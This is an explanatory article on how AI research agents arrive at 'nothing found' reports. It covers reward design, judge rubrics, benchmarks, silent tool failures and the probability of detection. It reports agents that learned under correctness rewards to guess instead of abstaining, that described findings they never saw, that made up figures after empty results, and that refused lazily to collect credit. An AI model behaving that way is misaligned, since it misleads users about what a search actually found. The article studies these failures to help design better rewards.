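# Telling honest null results from insufficient search in AI research agents

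## Research agents, their rewards and the report of "nothing found"

A research agent is a language model that searches for information, reads sources over many steps and then reports an answer. Commercial examples include OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit. The answer may be a single fact, or it may be a structured report with citations for a question that has no one objective answer, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*. A null report is a final report that the agent searched and did not find what the user asked for.

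Null reports can be as useful as positive findings. A team planning a clinical trial, for instance, wants to know whether anybody has already run it. But null reports are also very easy to produce, because an agent that gives up after two queries will usually have found nothing.

### From question to report

Suppose a user asks whether any randomised trial has compared drug A with drug B in children. The model first writes out its reasoning about where such a trial might appear, then writes a search query in a fixed format. The software that runs the model detects the format, sends the query to a search engine and appends the results to the text the model reads. The model may then search again with different words, open one of the pages, or write its answer.

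*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open research agent with 8 billion parameters that has only four actions: think, call a tool, cite and answer. The agent loops through these until the model chooses "answer", so the model decides when it has searched enough, within any step limit the software sets.

Most published training experiments on null reports use small agents, typically with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that answer questions from Wikipedia and may search only three or four times. The results show clearly how a reward changes an agent's habits, but it is less certain how far the numbers apply to larger agents that search the open web at length.

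Ordinary search tools make it harder for an agent to arrive at a null report. A typical tool returns the best-matching passages it has, however poor the match, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, point out that the agent therefore gets irrelevant text instead of a signal that the search failed. The agent then has to infer from these poor matches that what it was looking for is absent.

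### Training by reward

Developers commonly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all the reasoning, queries, search results and the final answer.

The reward often arrives only once, at the end of the rollout, and depends only on the final answer. Li and colleagues write this outcome-only reward as

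R(q, τ) = g(ŷ(τ), y*)

where q is the question, τ the rollout, ŷ(τ) the answer at its end and y* the reference answer. The function g compares the two answers. Under exact match, it gives 1 if they agree and 0 if they do not. The attraction is cheapness: nobody has to write out a model search for the agent to copy. A question, its answer and a reliable comparison are enough.

Many search agents learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each question the current model produces a group of rollouts, and the procedure scores each one against the others. If rollout i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

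A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight rollouts on a question are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one gets about −0.58.

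When the reward comes only at the end, the same advantage applies to every word the model wrote in that rollout. A well-chosen query in a failed rollout becomes less likely, along with the bad answer that followed it. If all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model learns essentially nothing from the question.

A reward this sparse gives little guidance on how to search. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a search agent on correctness alone. The agent's score climbed, flattened at around 2,000 training steps and stayed below that of a version of Search-R1, an earlier published search agent, with only 3 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that the reward carries no information about when to search again, how to repair a weak query or when the evidence is enough. A null report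 depends on the last of these judgements.

### Tasks without an answer key

Exact match needs a reference answer, and many research tasks have none. A request to compare treatments or survey a market admits many good reports, which may rest on different sources. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that the grading method of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions with short, checkable answers, does not transfer to the long reports, full of separate claims, that research products deliver. Even for the yes-or-no question about drugs A and B, somebody must establish that the trial does not exist before "no" can go in the answer key.

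Developers therefore often hand the scoring to a judge, which is a second language model that reads the agent's work and grades it. In the method that Shao and colleagues use, each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. The judge gives the final response 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The rubric score is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the sum of the positive weights, and it feeds into GRPO where the exact-match score would otherwise go. (Shao and colleagues add smaller rewards for format, use of search and citations.)

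Rubrics can be very detailed. For *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 203 research tasks from daily life and office work, experts spent more than 4,500 hours writing 4,014 criteria, about twenty per task. Some tasks deliberately require the agent to acknowledge missing evidence, so a rubric can in principle give credit for a null report where an answer key would have no entry. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), however, even the best judges fell below 55% accuracy at detecting flaws planted in research agents' work. Even a perfect judge would have trouble if it saw only the final report, because two agents can write the same sentence after very different searches.

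### How rewarding only correct answers removes null reports

An agent that has searched without success can either abstain or give its best guess, which has some probability p of matching the answer key. Abstention here means any refusal to give an answer, whatever search came before it, so null reports are one kind of abstention. Under a correctness-only reward, the average reward is p for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is rewarded more whenever p is above zero.

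Under GRPO, this steadily favours guessing over abstaining. Suppose that of the eight rollouts above, two gave the right answer, three guessed wrongly and three ended in "I don't know". The wrong guesses and the abstentions all receive an advantage of −0.58. If no rollout had been right, all eight would have received an advantage of zero. When every training question has an answer, an abstention can therefore never receive a positive advantage, while a guess sometimes does. This is true whether the agent abstained after one query or after a long, careful search.

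This incentive also exists outside search. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that grading answers as simply right or wrong rewards bluffing over admitting uncertainty. Of the popular leaderboard evaluations it reviewed, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a search agent. It compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, with a variant trained for search using GRPO with a correctness reward. Both models answered 80 questions that each required several linked facts, and the prompt told them to write "I don't know" if they could not solve one. The original model did so on 18.75% of the questions and the search-trained variant on 3.65%.

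Over the same training, accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, as its designers intended, but the share of wrong answers also rose, from 40% to about 45%. In the sample of 80 questions, the trained variant gave roughly twelve fewer "I don't know" answers, eight more right answers and four more wrong ones. The four extra wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The fall in abstentions from fifteen to about three is harder to explain that way.

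All of those questions had answers, so every "I don't know" was in a sense a missed opportunity. A sharper test removes the evidence, which makes abstention the right response. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) did this in *EchoSpec* by hiding from the agent's search tool the passages that contained the answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe, which rewards exact matches, under a prompt that explicitly allowed abstention. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of the questions whose evidence was hidden. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

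The 47% should be treated with some caution, because the models that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Much of what training removed was therefore a general readiness to abstain, and only a small part was an ability to notice missing evidence. The prompt also affected abstention. The released version of Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions under its own prompt, but on 36.6% under a prompt that permitted abstention. Released agents may therefore fail to report unsuccessful searches partly because their instructions never mention that option. Instructions cannot be the only cause, since the new training runs eliminated abstention even when the prompt permitted it.

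Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *To Answer or to Abstain*. When they trained agents on Wikipedia questions and gave no reward for abstaining, the agents abstained on 0.2% to 1.7% of questions.

Larger and newer models can show the pattern too. When Chandradevan and colleagues removed the evidence for 557 questions from a Wikipedia index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on fewer than 3% of them with an ordinary search tool. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 16% of the questions in one dataset and 41% in the other, so a more capable model does not necessarily abstain more. The experiment cannot show whether a correctness reward causes this, because it tested finished models and did not vary their training. Sonnet and Opus answered roughly 28% to 42% of the questions correctly from memory, depending on the model and the dataset. Such answers may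 satisfy a user who wants only the answer, but they mislead one who wants to know what the search found.

### Two errors, and three agents that found nothing

An honest null report deserves credit because it follows an adequate search and describes that search accurately. It can still be mistaken, since even a good search may miss something. A premature null report doesn't deserve credit because it follows too little search to support it.

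A reward can go wrong by denying credit for an honest null or by giving credit for a premature one. Correctness-only training gives no credit for an honest null, so the agent learns to invent an answer when its search fails. But if every "none found" gets some credit, the agent can collect it without searching. Zhang and colleagues observe that writing a refusal takes far less work than a search of several steps, and that models tend towards what they call "lazy refusal". In some of their runs, even a small fixed credit produced an agent that refused nearly everything.

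The question about the two drugs shows why it is hard to avoid both errors at once. Three agents receive the question, and all three report "none found".

- The two-query agent typed the names of both drugs into a search engine, tried once more with the word "children" and stopped.
- The four-source agent searched two trial registries and two databases of medical literature.
- The rewording agent ran forty queries, all of them variations on a single phrase.

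All three agents end with the same sentence, so a reward that depends only on that sentence must be the same for all three. If the reward is zero, the four-source agent gets nothing for a serious search and would have done better to name a plausible trial. If the reward is positive, the two-query agent gets as much as the four-source agent for a fraction of the work. Counting queries would catch the two-query agent, but it would rank the rewording agent highest, even though its forty versions of one phrase may have returned much the same pages each time.

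The differences between the agents are visible only in the search record, which is the software's log of each agent's queries, results and pages read. Even the log does not show whether the trial exists, because the four-source agent may have missed one listed in a third registry, or one whose published summary never mentions that the patients were children.

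## What "nothing found" claims and how much it proves

The three agents that looked for a trial of drug A against drug B in children all wrote "none found". A reader can take those words in at least five ways:

- *The trial does not exist.* This is true if nobody has ever run one, however well or badly the agent searched.
- *The trial is not in the sources searched.* This is true if none of the registries and databases the agent used holds a record of it. If a hospital ran the trial but never registered or published it, the statement is true even though the trial exists.
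- *This search did not find the trial.* This is true if nothing the agent read led it to the trial. The record may still sit in one of those registries under an older name for drug B.
- *The available record cannot settle the matter.* This is true if everything the agent can read fits both possibilities. A registry might list a trial of the two drugs, for instance, without giving the patients' ages.
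- *The agent did not look.* This is true if the agent ran no search with a real chance of finding the trial.

If the trial does not exist, it is not in the sources, and the search cannot have found it. But a search that finds nothing does not prove that the trial does not exist, because the search may have missed it or the sources may not include it. The user usually wants to know whether the trial exists, while the agent has direct evidence only that its search did not find it. Even an agent that barely looked can truthfully write "my search did not find it".

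When a log lacks the evidence needed to tell whether something happened, reasoning harder about the log does not help. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, studied this problem in groups of agents that share a memory and have duties, such as cancelling an order once a manager withdraws approval. If the log contains no cancellation, the agents may not have cancelled, or the logging software may not have covered the channel that carried the cancellation. The experiment used 398 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair meeting its duty and the other violating it. Deleting one kind of evidence made the two logs identical in 328 pairs. A judge that reads only the log and always gives the same verdict on the same text must be wrong about one run in each of those 328 pairs. Restoring the evidence made the two runs distinguishable in 321 of them.

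### When absence justifies a "no"

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give an exact condition for moving from "not mentioned" to "no". Their benchmark, CROWN-QA, tests whether language models apply it. Each question q has a scope S(q), meaning the range of people, dates, documents and so on that it asks about. The evidence E has its own scope S(E), the range it covers. In every CROWN-QA question the evidence fails to mention the thing in question, and the model has to decide what follows. The correct answer depends on a quantity c:

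c = 1 if E is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E); otherwise c = 0

The correct answer is "no" if c = 1, which the benchmark labels Certified-Negative, and "unknown" if c = 0. A "no" therefore requires evidence that is complete for its own scope, and that scope must contain the scope of the question.

Suppose a user asks whether any paper at a fictional conference, MLConf 2024, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer depends on what kind of list it is, even if the titles are the same. If it is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is the top twenty results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown", because the list is incomplete. If it is the official index of the main track, the answer is also "unknown", because the index is complete for that track but a matching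 paper could have appeared in another.

Over-closure is the error of answering "no" when the evidence supports only "unknown", and under-closure is the error of answering "unknown" when the evidence supports "no". A fair test has to measure both, because a model that always answers "unknown" would avoid over-closure but miss every "no" that the evidence supports.

The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 synthetic pairs in five domains, including student records, grant rules and drug contraindications. The two examples in a pair have the same question and facts and differ only in what the evidence covers. The evidence that fails to support a "no" is incomplete in half of the pairs and complete only for too narrow a scope in the rest. A second part contains 533 sets of three examples from real conference proceedings and drug labels.

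Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models. The table gives their results on the synthetic pairs, first with a bare instruction and then with the rule spelled out and a request to reason step by step.

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both members of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% → 28% | 22% → 4% | 43% → 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% → 12% | 12% → 8% | 48% → 80% |
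| Gemma-4-12B | 76% → 25% | 1% → 5% | 23% → 71% |

Under the bare instruction, Gemma answered "no" to nearly everything and did no better than chance, since tossing a coin for each answer would get both members right in 25% of pairs.

When the text stated outright whether a list was complete, the models with the rule and step-by-step reasoning could apply the rule, and got 95% to 100% of the complete-or-incomplete pairs right. Most of the remaining errors came when they had to infer completeness from the type of source, because they treated incomplete sources as complete. In one such pair, the first version lists three titles in a conference's "master index" and the second lists the same three in its "highlights digest". On pairs of this kind, the models were right about the complete source 92% to 99% of the time but about the incomplete one only 7% to 22% of the time.

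Results on the real proceedings were similar. Under the same prompt, the three models correctly answered "unknown" in 94% to nearly 100% of cases when they saw the full index of only one of the two collections in question. When they saw a selection of titles from both, the figures were 67% for Qwen, 28% for Haiku and 3% for Gemma. When the prompt stated the rule but didn't ask for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including those where the index was complete.

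This matters for research agents because search results are incomplete in the same way. Five passages from a search tool look like a list, but nothing in them shows how much the tool left out. However, CROWN-QA gives the model its evidence, so it tests only the last step of a search. It is also uncertain how larger models would do.

### Absent from the results or absent from the record

An agent that reads the first page of results has examined only what its queries retrieved, which may be a small part of what it could have reached. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* for auditors who check whether a software system has supplied all the required records. They work at a security company and base their argument on constructed cases rather than experiments, but the distinction also applies to research agents.

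The weakest claim an auditor can make is that the current retrieval contains no suitable record, which leaves open the possibility that the query missed one. To claim that the whole accessible record contains none, the auditor needs reason to believe that the inspection reached everything that could qualify. For Wu and colleagues, the relevant considerations include which interfaces the inspection covered, how long the system keeps its records, how well the index works and whether another source could hold the same information. The auditor cannot make this stronger claim while even one doubtful candidate remains unchecked.

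A third claim is that no record ever existed. A record can be missing today because somebody deleted it, or because the system keeps records for only a year. For the drug question, a sponsor's web page about the trial may have gone offline, so even a perfect search of today's web would not show that there was never such a page.

Proving that no suitable record exists takes more evidence than proving that one does. An auditor can confirm that a record exists by inspecting that record alone, but showing that there is none requires an account of the whole search.

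### When the search tool fails without an error

So far the tools have worked as the agent believed, but they don't always. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, define a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns information too incomplete or distorted for the task, with no adequate warning to the agent or the user. In their example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records".

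Auditors tested 15 biological databases and similar tools and confirmed 91 such failures. Missing data or fields were the most common kind. The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that results might be cut short. The count of 91 does not measure how often these failures occur, because the auditors built their test cases around suspected faults.

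In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found failures that directly produce a false "nothing found". They queried a commercial service for looking up people at companies. A search for the job level "vp" at companies in a given size range returned 28,417 people, while the same search with "vice_president" returned none. The service did not recognise the longer term, but it reported success both times. An agent that guessed the longer term would have seen what looked like evidence that no such people existed.

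The SilentProbe experiments then gave twelve language models ordinary requests of this kind. Ninety-four runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of those runs the agent told the user that there was nothing to find, and in 28% it did so without any hedge. In another 12% it made up a figure. The agent tried a different term before answering in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those retries succeeded. One agent searched for "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", and found nothing each time because the service filed these jobs under "it".

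These retries all failed for the same reason: the agent was guessing among near-synonyms, and the service used a word that wasn't one of them. When Li and colleagues listed the permitted terms in the machine-readable description of the tool, failures on the affected field fell from 88 out of 88 attempts to 0 out of 89. The authors have ties to the company whose platform they used for the tests. Two other services produced no false empties, since the models could guess or read the accepted terms. The percentages therefore describe how agents behave after a silent failure and give little indication of how often one happens.

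Agents answer honestly much more often when a tool explicitly reports its failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for specific values, such as an account balance, and had the tool return nothing usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model asserted a value the tool had not supplied or blamed a made-up restriction. When the tool returned an explicit error, none of the answers were dishonest under a typical deployment prompt, compared with 45.3% when it reported success but blacked out the value and 8.1% when it returned empty results.

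That 8.1% is far below the 41% of false absences in the SilentProbe runs, probably because the questions differ. An empty reply is obviously not an answer to "what is the balance of this account?", but it looks just like an answer of zero to "how many vice presidents work at firms of this size?" An empty reply can also be mistaken for an answer when the question is whether something exists.

Search engines make the problem harder because they seldom return an empty list. In their experiment with hidden evidence, Chandradevan and colleagues also tested a tool that withheld irrelevant passages and reported that it had found nothing reliable. This message raised the average abstention rate for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 24% to 84%. When the tool instead returned its usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, the average rose only to 29%.

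Other agents changed their behavior little. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 raised their abstention rate from 1.4% to 3.2% on average and often answered from memory. Search-R1, trained on exact matches, still abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes's father was.

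The experimenters knew which questions had lost their evidence, so they could trigger the message for exactly those questions, but a real tool has to predict which ones they are. A simple predictor based on the search engine's relevance scores rarely refused answerable questions, but with Qwen3-8B it caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 37% in the other. A language model that judged the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also refused more than a quarter of the answerable questions.

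Some faults are easier to catch. An agent can detect an unrecognised filter, for instance, if it repeats the query without the filter and thousands of records appear. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes software that tests every tool result against properties that any correct result must have and checks failures a second time. With faults in a quarter of the cases, 3.3% of the answers given with this software were wrong, compared with 24.6% without it, but the agent using it answered only 67% of the tasks.

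### How much a failed search proves

Most searches fall between complete coverage and total failure, so they vary in how much evidence they provide. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the trial exists. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found the trial if it existed. Assume the search never reports a trial that does not exist.

A null can then come about in two ways. The trial exists and the search missed it, which has probability π(1 − d), or the trial does not exist, which has probability 1 − π. The two add up to 1 − πd. The probability that the trial exists, given that the search found nothing, is the first divided by the total:

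P(exists | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Suppose the trial has an even chance of existing, so π = 0.5. After a failed search with d = 0.2, the probability that it exists falls only slightly, to 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. After one with d = 0.9, it falls to 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. Both agents report "none found", but only the second search makes the trial unlikely to exist.

If d = 0, the formula returns π. This happened to the agent that asked for "vice_president": its query could not have found anybody, so the empty result was not evidence of absence. Even an occasional silent failure weakens a good search. If a search with d = 0.9 has a 30% chance of failing unnoticed, its true detection probability is 0.63, and the probability after a null rises from 0.09 to 0.27. If d = 1, the probability after a null is zero for any π below 1. The "no" that Min and colleagues certify is this limiting case,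 in which the evidence covers the full scope of the question and the reader misses nothing in it.

The detection probability also has two parts that are easy to confuse. Let a be the chance that the trial, if it exists, is in the sources searched, and r the chance that the search finds it if it is there. Then d = a × r. Suppose π = 0.5 again, and the agent thoroughly searches (r = 0.95) sources that hold only 60% of such trials (a = 0.6). Then d = 0.57, and after a null the probability that the trial exists is still 0.30, but the probability that it is in the sources and the agent missed it is only about 0.02. The null is therefore strong evidence that the trial is not in the sources searched but fairly weak evidence that it does not exist, so an agent that reports that the trial does not exist has overstated the result.

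The probability that the trial exists after a search finds nothing also depends on the starting probability, π. If π = 0.95, even a search with d = 0.9 leaves a probability of 0.66 that the trial exists. If π = 0.05, a weak search with d = 0.2 leaves 0.04. An agent that then writes "no such trial exists" will be right 96 times in 100, but it would have been right 95 times in 100 without searching, so the truth of a null report is a poor guide to the quality of the search behind it.

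### Why repetition adds so little

Several searches can together give stronger evidence that a trial doesn't exist than one search can, provided they fail for different reasons. Suppose three searches each have d = 0.5 and fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. All three miss an existing trial with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so their combined detection probability is 0.875. If all three find nothing, the probability that the trial exists falls from π = 0.5 to 0.11.

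If the agent runs the same search three times and the search engine is stable, the second and third runs return the same results as the first. The combined detection probability stays at 0.5, and the probability that the trial exists stays at 0.33.

In general, how much evidence each new failed search adds depends on its chance of succeeding *given that the earlier ones failed*. Rewording a query usually adds less than a fresh search but more than a repeat. It can add almost nothing, as when the agents tried "security" after "information security".

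The figures below for the three agents in the drug example are made up to illustrate how the quantities combine. Let π = 0.5.

The two-query agent ran a general web search and has d = 0.2, so its null leaves a probability of 0.44.

The rewording agent started with much the same query and ran forty variations on it, which returned nearly the same pages. If they raised d from 0.2 to 0.25, the probability that the trial exists is 0.43, close to the two-query agent's result despite twenty times as many queries. If the forty had been independent searches with d = 0.2 each, their combined detection probability would have exceeded 0.999, and finding nothing would have meant that the trial almost certainly did not exist.

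For the four-source agent, a trial missing from one registry or database may well appear in another, so d could plausibly reach 0.9, leaving a probability of 0.09 that a trial exists despite the empty search. But all four sources can also miss the same trial. If one trial in ten is neither registered nor published, d cannot rise above 0.9 however carefully the agent searches them. Writing to the drugs' manufacturers, which would fail for different reasons, might then help more than running another ten queries.

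### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The formula appears to contradict the well-known maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The geologist Thomas Sheppard printed the maxim in 1895, crediting a colleague, Dugald Bell, during an argument about whether glaciers had carried boulders across England. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He said that if the sea had once covered the land, it would have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found hardly any. In the terms used above, Bell thought d was high.

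The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that the maxim is false if taken literally. He argues that if finding a fossil would support a hypothesis, the fossil must be more likely to turn up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Failing to find it must then be more likely when the hypothesis is false, so failure counts against the hypothesis at least a little. On this view, the maxim still works as a rough rule because the effect is often small enough to ignore safely. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, also analyses the maxim in terms of probabilities, and notes that such reasoning is common in astronomy, archaeology, biology and medicine.

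Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts the one-step argument but thinks it misses what scientists mean by the maxim. An expedition might look for fossils of an intermediate form between two species and find none. How strongly this counts against the form's existence depends on how likely the expedition was to find such a fossil if the form had existed. That depends on where the animals lived, what ate them, how often their remains fossilized and whether the fossils lay where the expedition dug. Different scientists will put different probabilities on all of these. They can agree that the failed dig is evidence against the form's existence, but not on how strong that evidence is. They therefore can't agree whether the form probably never existed or nobody has dug enough. Strevens concludes that absence of evidence is usually some evidence of absence, but not *objective*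 evidence.

A successful dig does not have this problem. Nobody can find a fossil of a form that never existed, so a single genuine find proves that the form existed, however unlikely the find was. Similarly, an agent that finds the drug trial can give the user a link, and the user doesn't need to know how likely the agent was to find it. But if the agent finds nothing, the user has to accept some value of d to judge how strongly that result suggests the trial doesn't exist.

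Strevens also excludes two cases as evidence, an expedition that has not yet reported and one whose truck broke down on the way to the site. His argument applies only to a dig that went to plan. This condition is the difficult part for a research agent. An agent that reports a null prematurely is like an expedition that reports without having reached the site, and an agent whose tool failed silently is like an expedition that unknowingly dug in the wrong place.

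Matthew Brewer defends arguments from absence on different grounds. Geologists disagree about when the Earth's crust began to move in plates, and some infer a late start because telltale rocks are missing from older layers. So much ancient rock is gone that geologists were perhaps never likely to find such traces, which makes the inference weak by the formula. Brewer thinks the inference is still worth making because making it leads researchers to examine the supporting assumptions, such as whether the missing rocks would have survived. This is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't strengthen the null, so it gives little help to a user who has to decide today whether to fund a trial.

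Sober and Strevens agree on the arithmetic but dispute whether a detection probability that nobody can determine precisely belongs in science. That question may be unanswerable for extinct animals, but it is partly practical for a search agent, because a developer can estimate the probability by running the same agent repeatedly on things that do exist and counting how often it finds them.

### Detection probability in search theory

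People who look for lost ships and aircraft have long had to put a number on d. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked on the problem for the US Navy during the Second World War, when the targets were submarines. For a searcher who moves at random through an area, Koopman's standard formula is

d = 1 − e^(−WL/A)

where A is the size of the area, L the distance the searcher travels and W the sweep width, roughly the width of the strip within which the searcher can spot the target. If the strips add up to the whole area, so that WL/A = 1, d is only 0.63, because random strips overlap and leave gaps. Doubling the effort brings it to 0.86, and tripling it to 0.95.

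The formula holds only if the searcher's path is spread across the area. A ship that sails the same strip forty times travels forty times as far as it would in one pass, but if the strip covers a twentieth of the area, d cannot exceed 0.05. The rewording agent's forty queries have the same weakness.

Searchers also use d to decide where to look next. They divide the area into cells, give each cell a probability of containing the target, and update all the probabilities after every failed search. The probability for the cell they just searched falls by an amount that depends on d, and the others rise somewhat.

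The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows what can happen when d is overestimated. Ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing, which seemed to rule out a large area near the aircraft's last known position. Later searches elsewhere also failed. Analysts then allowed for the possibility that both beacons had failed. This lowered the estimated detection probability of the acoustic search and made the area likely again. Searchers found the wreck there in April 2011, about a week after the search resumed.

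Research agents have no equivalent of a sweep width, because the pages relevant to a question are not spread over a measurable area and an agent seldom knows how many there are. A developer can measure d on questions with planted answers, or estimate from the search record how much of the relevant material the agent reached. Either figure applies to a new question only if that question is about as hard to search as the ones used to obtain the figure.

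## Why a fixed reward for "nothing found" teaches agents to stop searching

The detection probability d determines how much a failed search proves, but it also affects whether searching pays. Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of w1 for finding the drug trial and w0 for a null report, and that searching costs the agent c in the same units. An agent that reports a null straight away gets w0. An agent that searches finds the trial with probability πd and otherwise reports a null, so on average it gets

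πd·w1 + (1 − πd)·w0 − c

Searching pays only if this is at least w0, which simplifies to

πd(w1 − w0) ≥ c

The left side is the chance of finding the trial multiplied by the extra reward for finding it. Raising w0, the reward for a null result, shrinks this product. If a null earns as much as a find, the agent gains no reward by searching, however likely the trial is to exist.

Suppose the trial probably doesn't exist (π = 0.1), but a search would find it 80% of the time if it does (d = 0.8). A find earns 1 (w1), a null earns 0.5, and searching subtracts 0.1 (c). The expected gain from searching is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, which is less than the deduction, so the agent does better to report "none found" without looking. Even a null reward of zero would not make searching worthwhile, because the gain would rise only to 0.08. If searching subtracted 0.05 instead, the agent would search when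 a null earned nothing but not when it earned 0.5. The break-even null reward would be w1 − c/(πd) = 0.375.

The gain also shrinks as π falls. A fixed null reward therefore discourages searching most when the answer is probably "no", which is when users most often need an honest null.

In practice, an agent decides after each query whether to send another. Each failed query lowers the probability that the trial exists, which lowers the expected gain from the next query. The table shows this for an agent that starts at π = 0.5. Each query has a 0.3 chance of finding the trial if it exists, queries fail independently, and each query subtracts 0.05 from the reward.

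| Query | Probability that the trial exists | Gain if a null earns 0 | Gain if a null earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.099 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.077 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.022 |

With no reward for a null result, the agent sends five queries before the gain from another query falls below the penalty for sending it. With a null reward of 0.5, it stops after two. The probability that the trial exists is 0.14 after five failed queries and 0.33 after two, but the agent writes "none found" in both cases.

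Setting w0 to zero keeps the agent searching but brings back the incentive to guess once the search has failed.

### Paying people for research that may fail

Economists have studied much the same problem in the pay of researchers. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) models an employer who hires a worker for a project that may be good or bad. In each period the worker either works, at a cost, or shirks, and the employer cannot see which. The project succeeds only if it is good and the worker works, so a failure looks the same to the employer whether the project was bad or the worker shirked.

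Halac and colleagues' contracts therefore pay more for success than for failure, using either a bonus for success or a penalty for each period without it. Publishers do something similar when they pay authors an advance and reclaim it if no book arrives. In one of the penalty contracts, the last period's penalty equals the cost of working divided by the current chance of success. Here that is c/(πd), the smallest gap between w1 and w0 at which searching is worthwhile. The model also shows why a reward for a null result at the end of a search weakens the incentive for every earlier query, because a larger payment for failing later makes it less urgent to succeed now.

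The problem is much easier if the employer can see the work, because the employer can then pay the worker's cost for each period worked, whatever the outcome, and tell the worker when to stop.

*Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2025) rules this out by assuming that the employer sees only what the searcher finally chooses. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, pays for each and may keep one prize. The best strategy gives every box a threshold, called its fair cap, at which the expected excess of the prize over the threshold equals the cost of opening the box. The searcher stops once the best prize in hand is worth more than the fair cap of the next box. A null reward works like a prize that the searcher holds before opening anything. For a box that pays w1 with probability πd, the fair cap is w1 − c/(πd), the same break-even value as before.

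Paying for some failures can still make sense. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can use a known method, try a new one or shirk. Rewarding early success pushes the worker towards the known method. If the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the cheapest contract that encourages it can include a payment for early failure, because such a failure suggests that the worker tried something new. But shirking causes failures too, so the contract must also offer a large reward for later success, which a shirker would probably miss. *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) tested this combination in the laboratory and found that people explored more under it than under a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay.

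In Manso's model, a worker who fails in the final period earns nothing, because paying for that failure would only encourage shirking. Rewarding failure also leads to shirking if the employer can promise pay for only one period at a time. A rollout scored once, at its end, is close to this situation, because there is no later period to balance the reward for a null report.

Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, asks whether pay should depend on what a worker reports before succeeding. The worker may privately see a promising result and can hide it or invent one. The employer would like to offer a smaller bonus after good news, because the worker then needs less incentive to continue, but that gives the worker a reason to hide the news. Li proves that an optimal contract can pay only for success, with the bonus for each possible success date set in advance.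 A null report is closer to bad news, which Li treats more briefly. Under some conditions, the employer stops the project after bad news and the worker has no reason to misreport.

These results support giving little or no reward for an unverified null, but two of their assumptions fail for research agents. Halac and colleagues assume that a worker who shirks cannot succeed, but a language model can sometimes match the answer key by guessing. They also assume that the employer gets nothing from a failed project, but a user can act on a well-supported null.

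### What searching costs a language model

A language model doesn't get tired, and none of the rewards in the experiments below deducts anything for a query. A developer could add a penalty for queries or for computing time. Without either, c has to represent something else.

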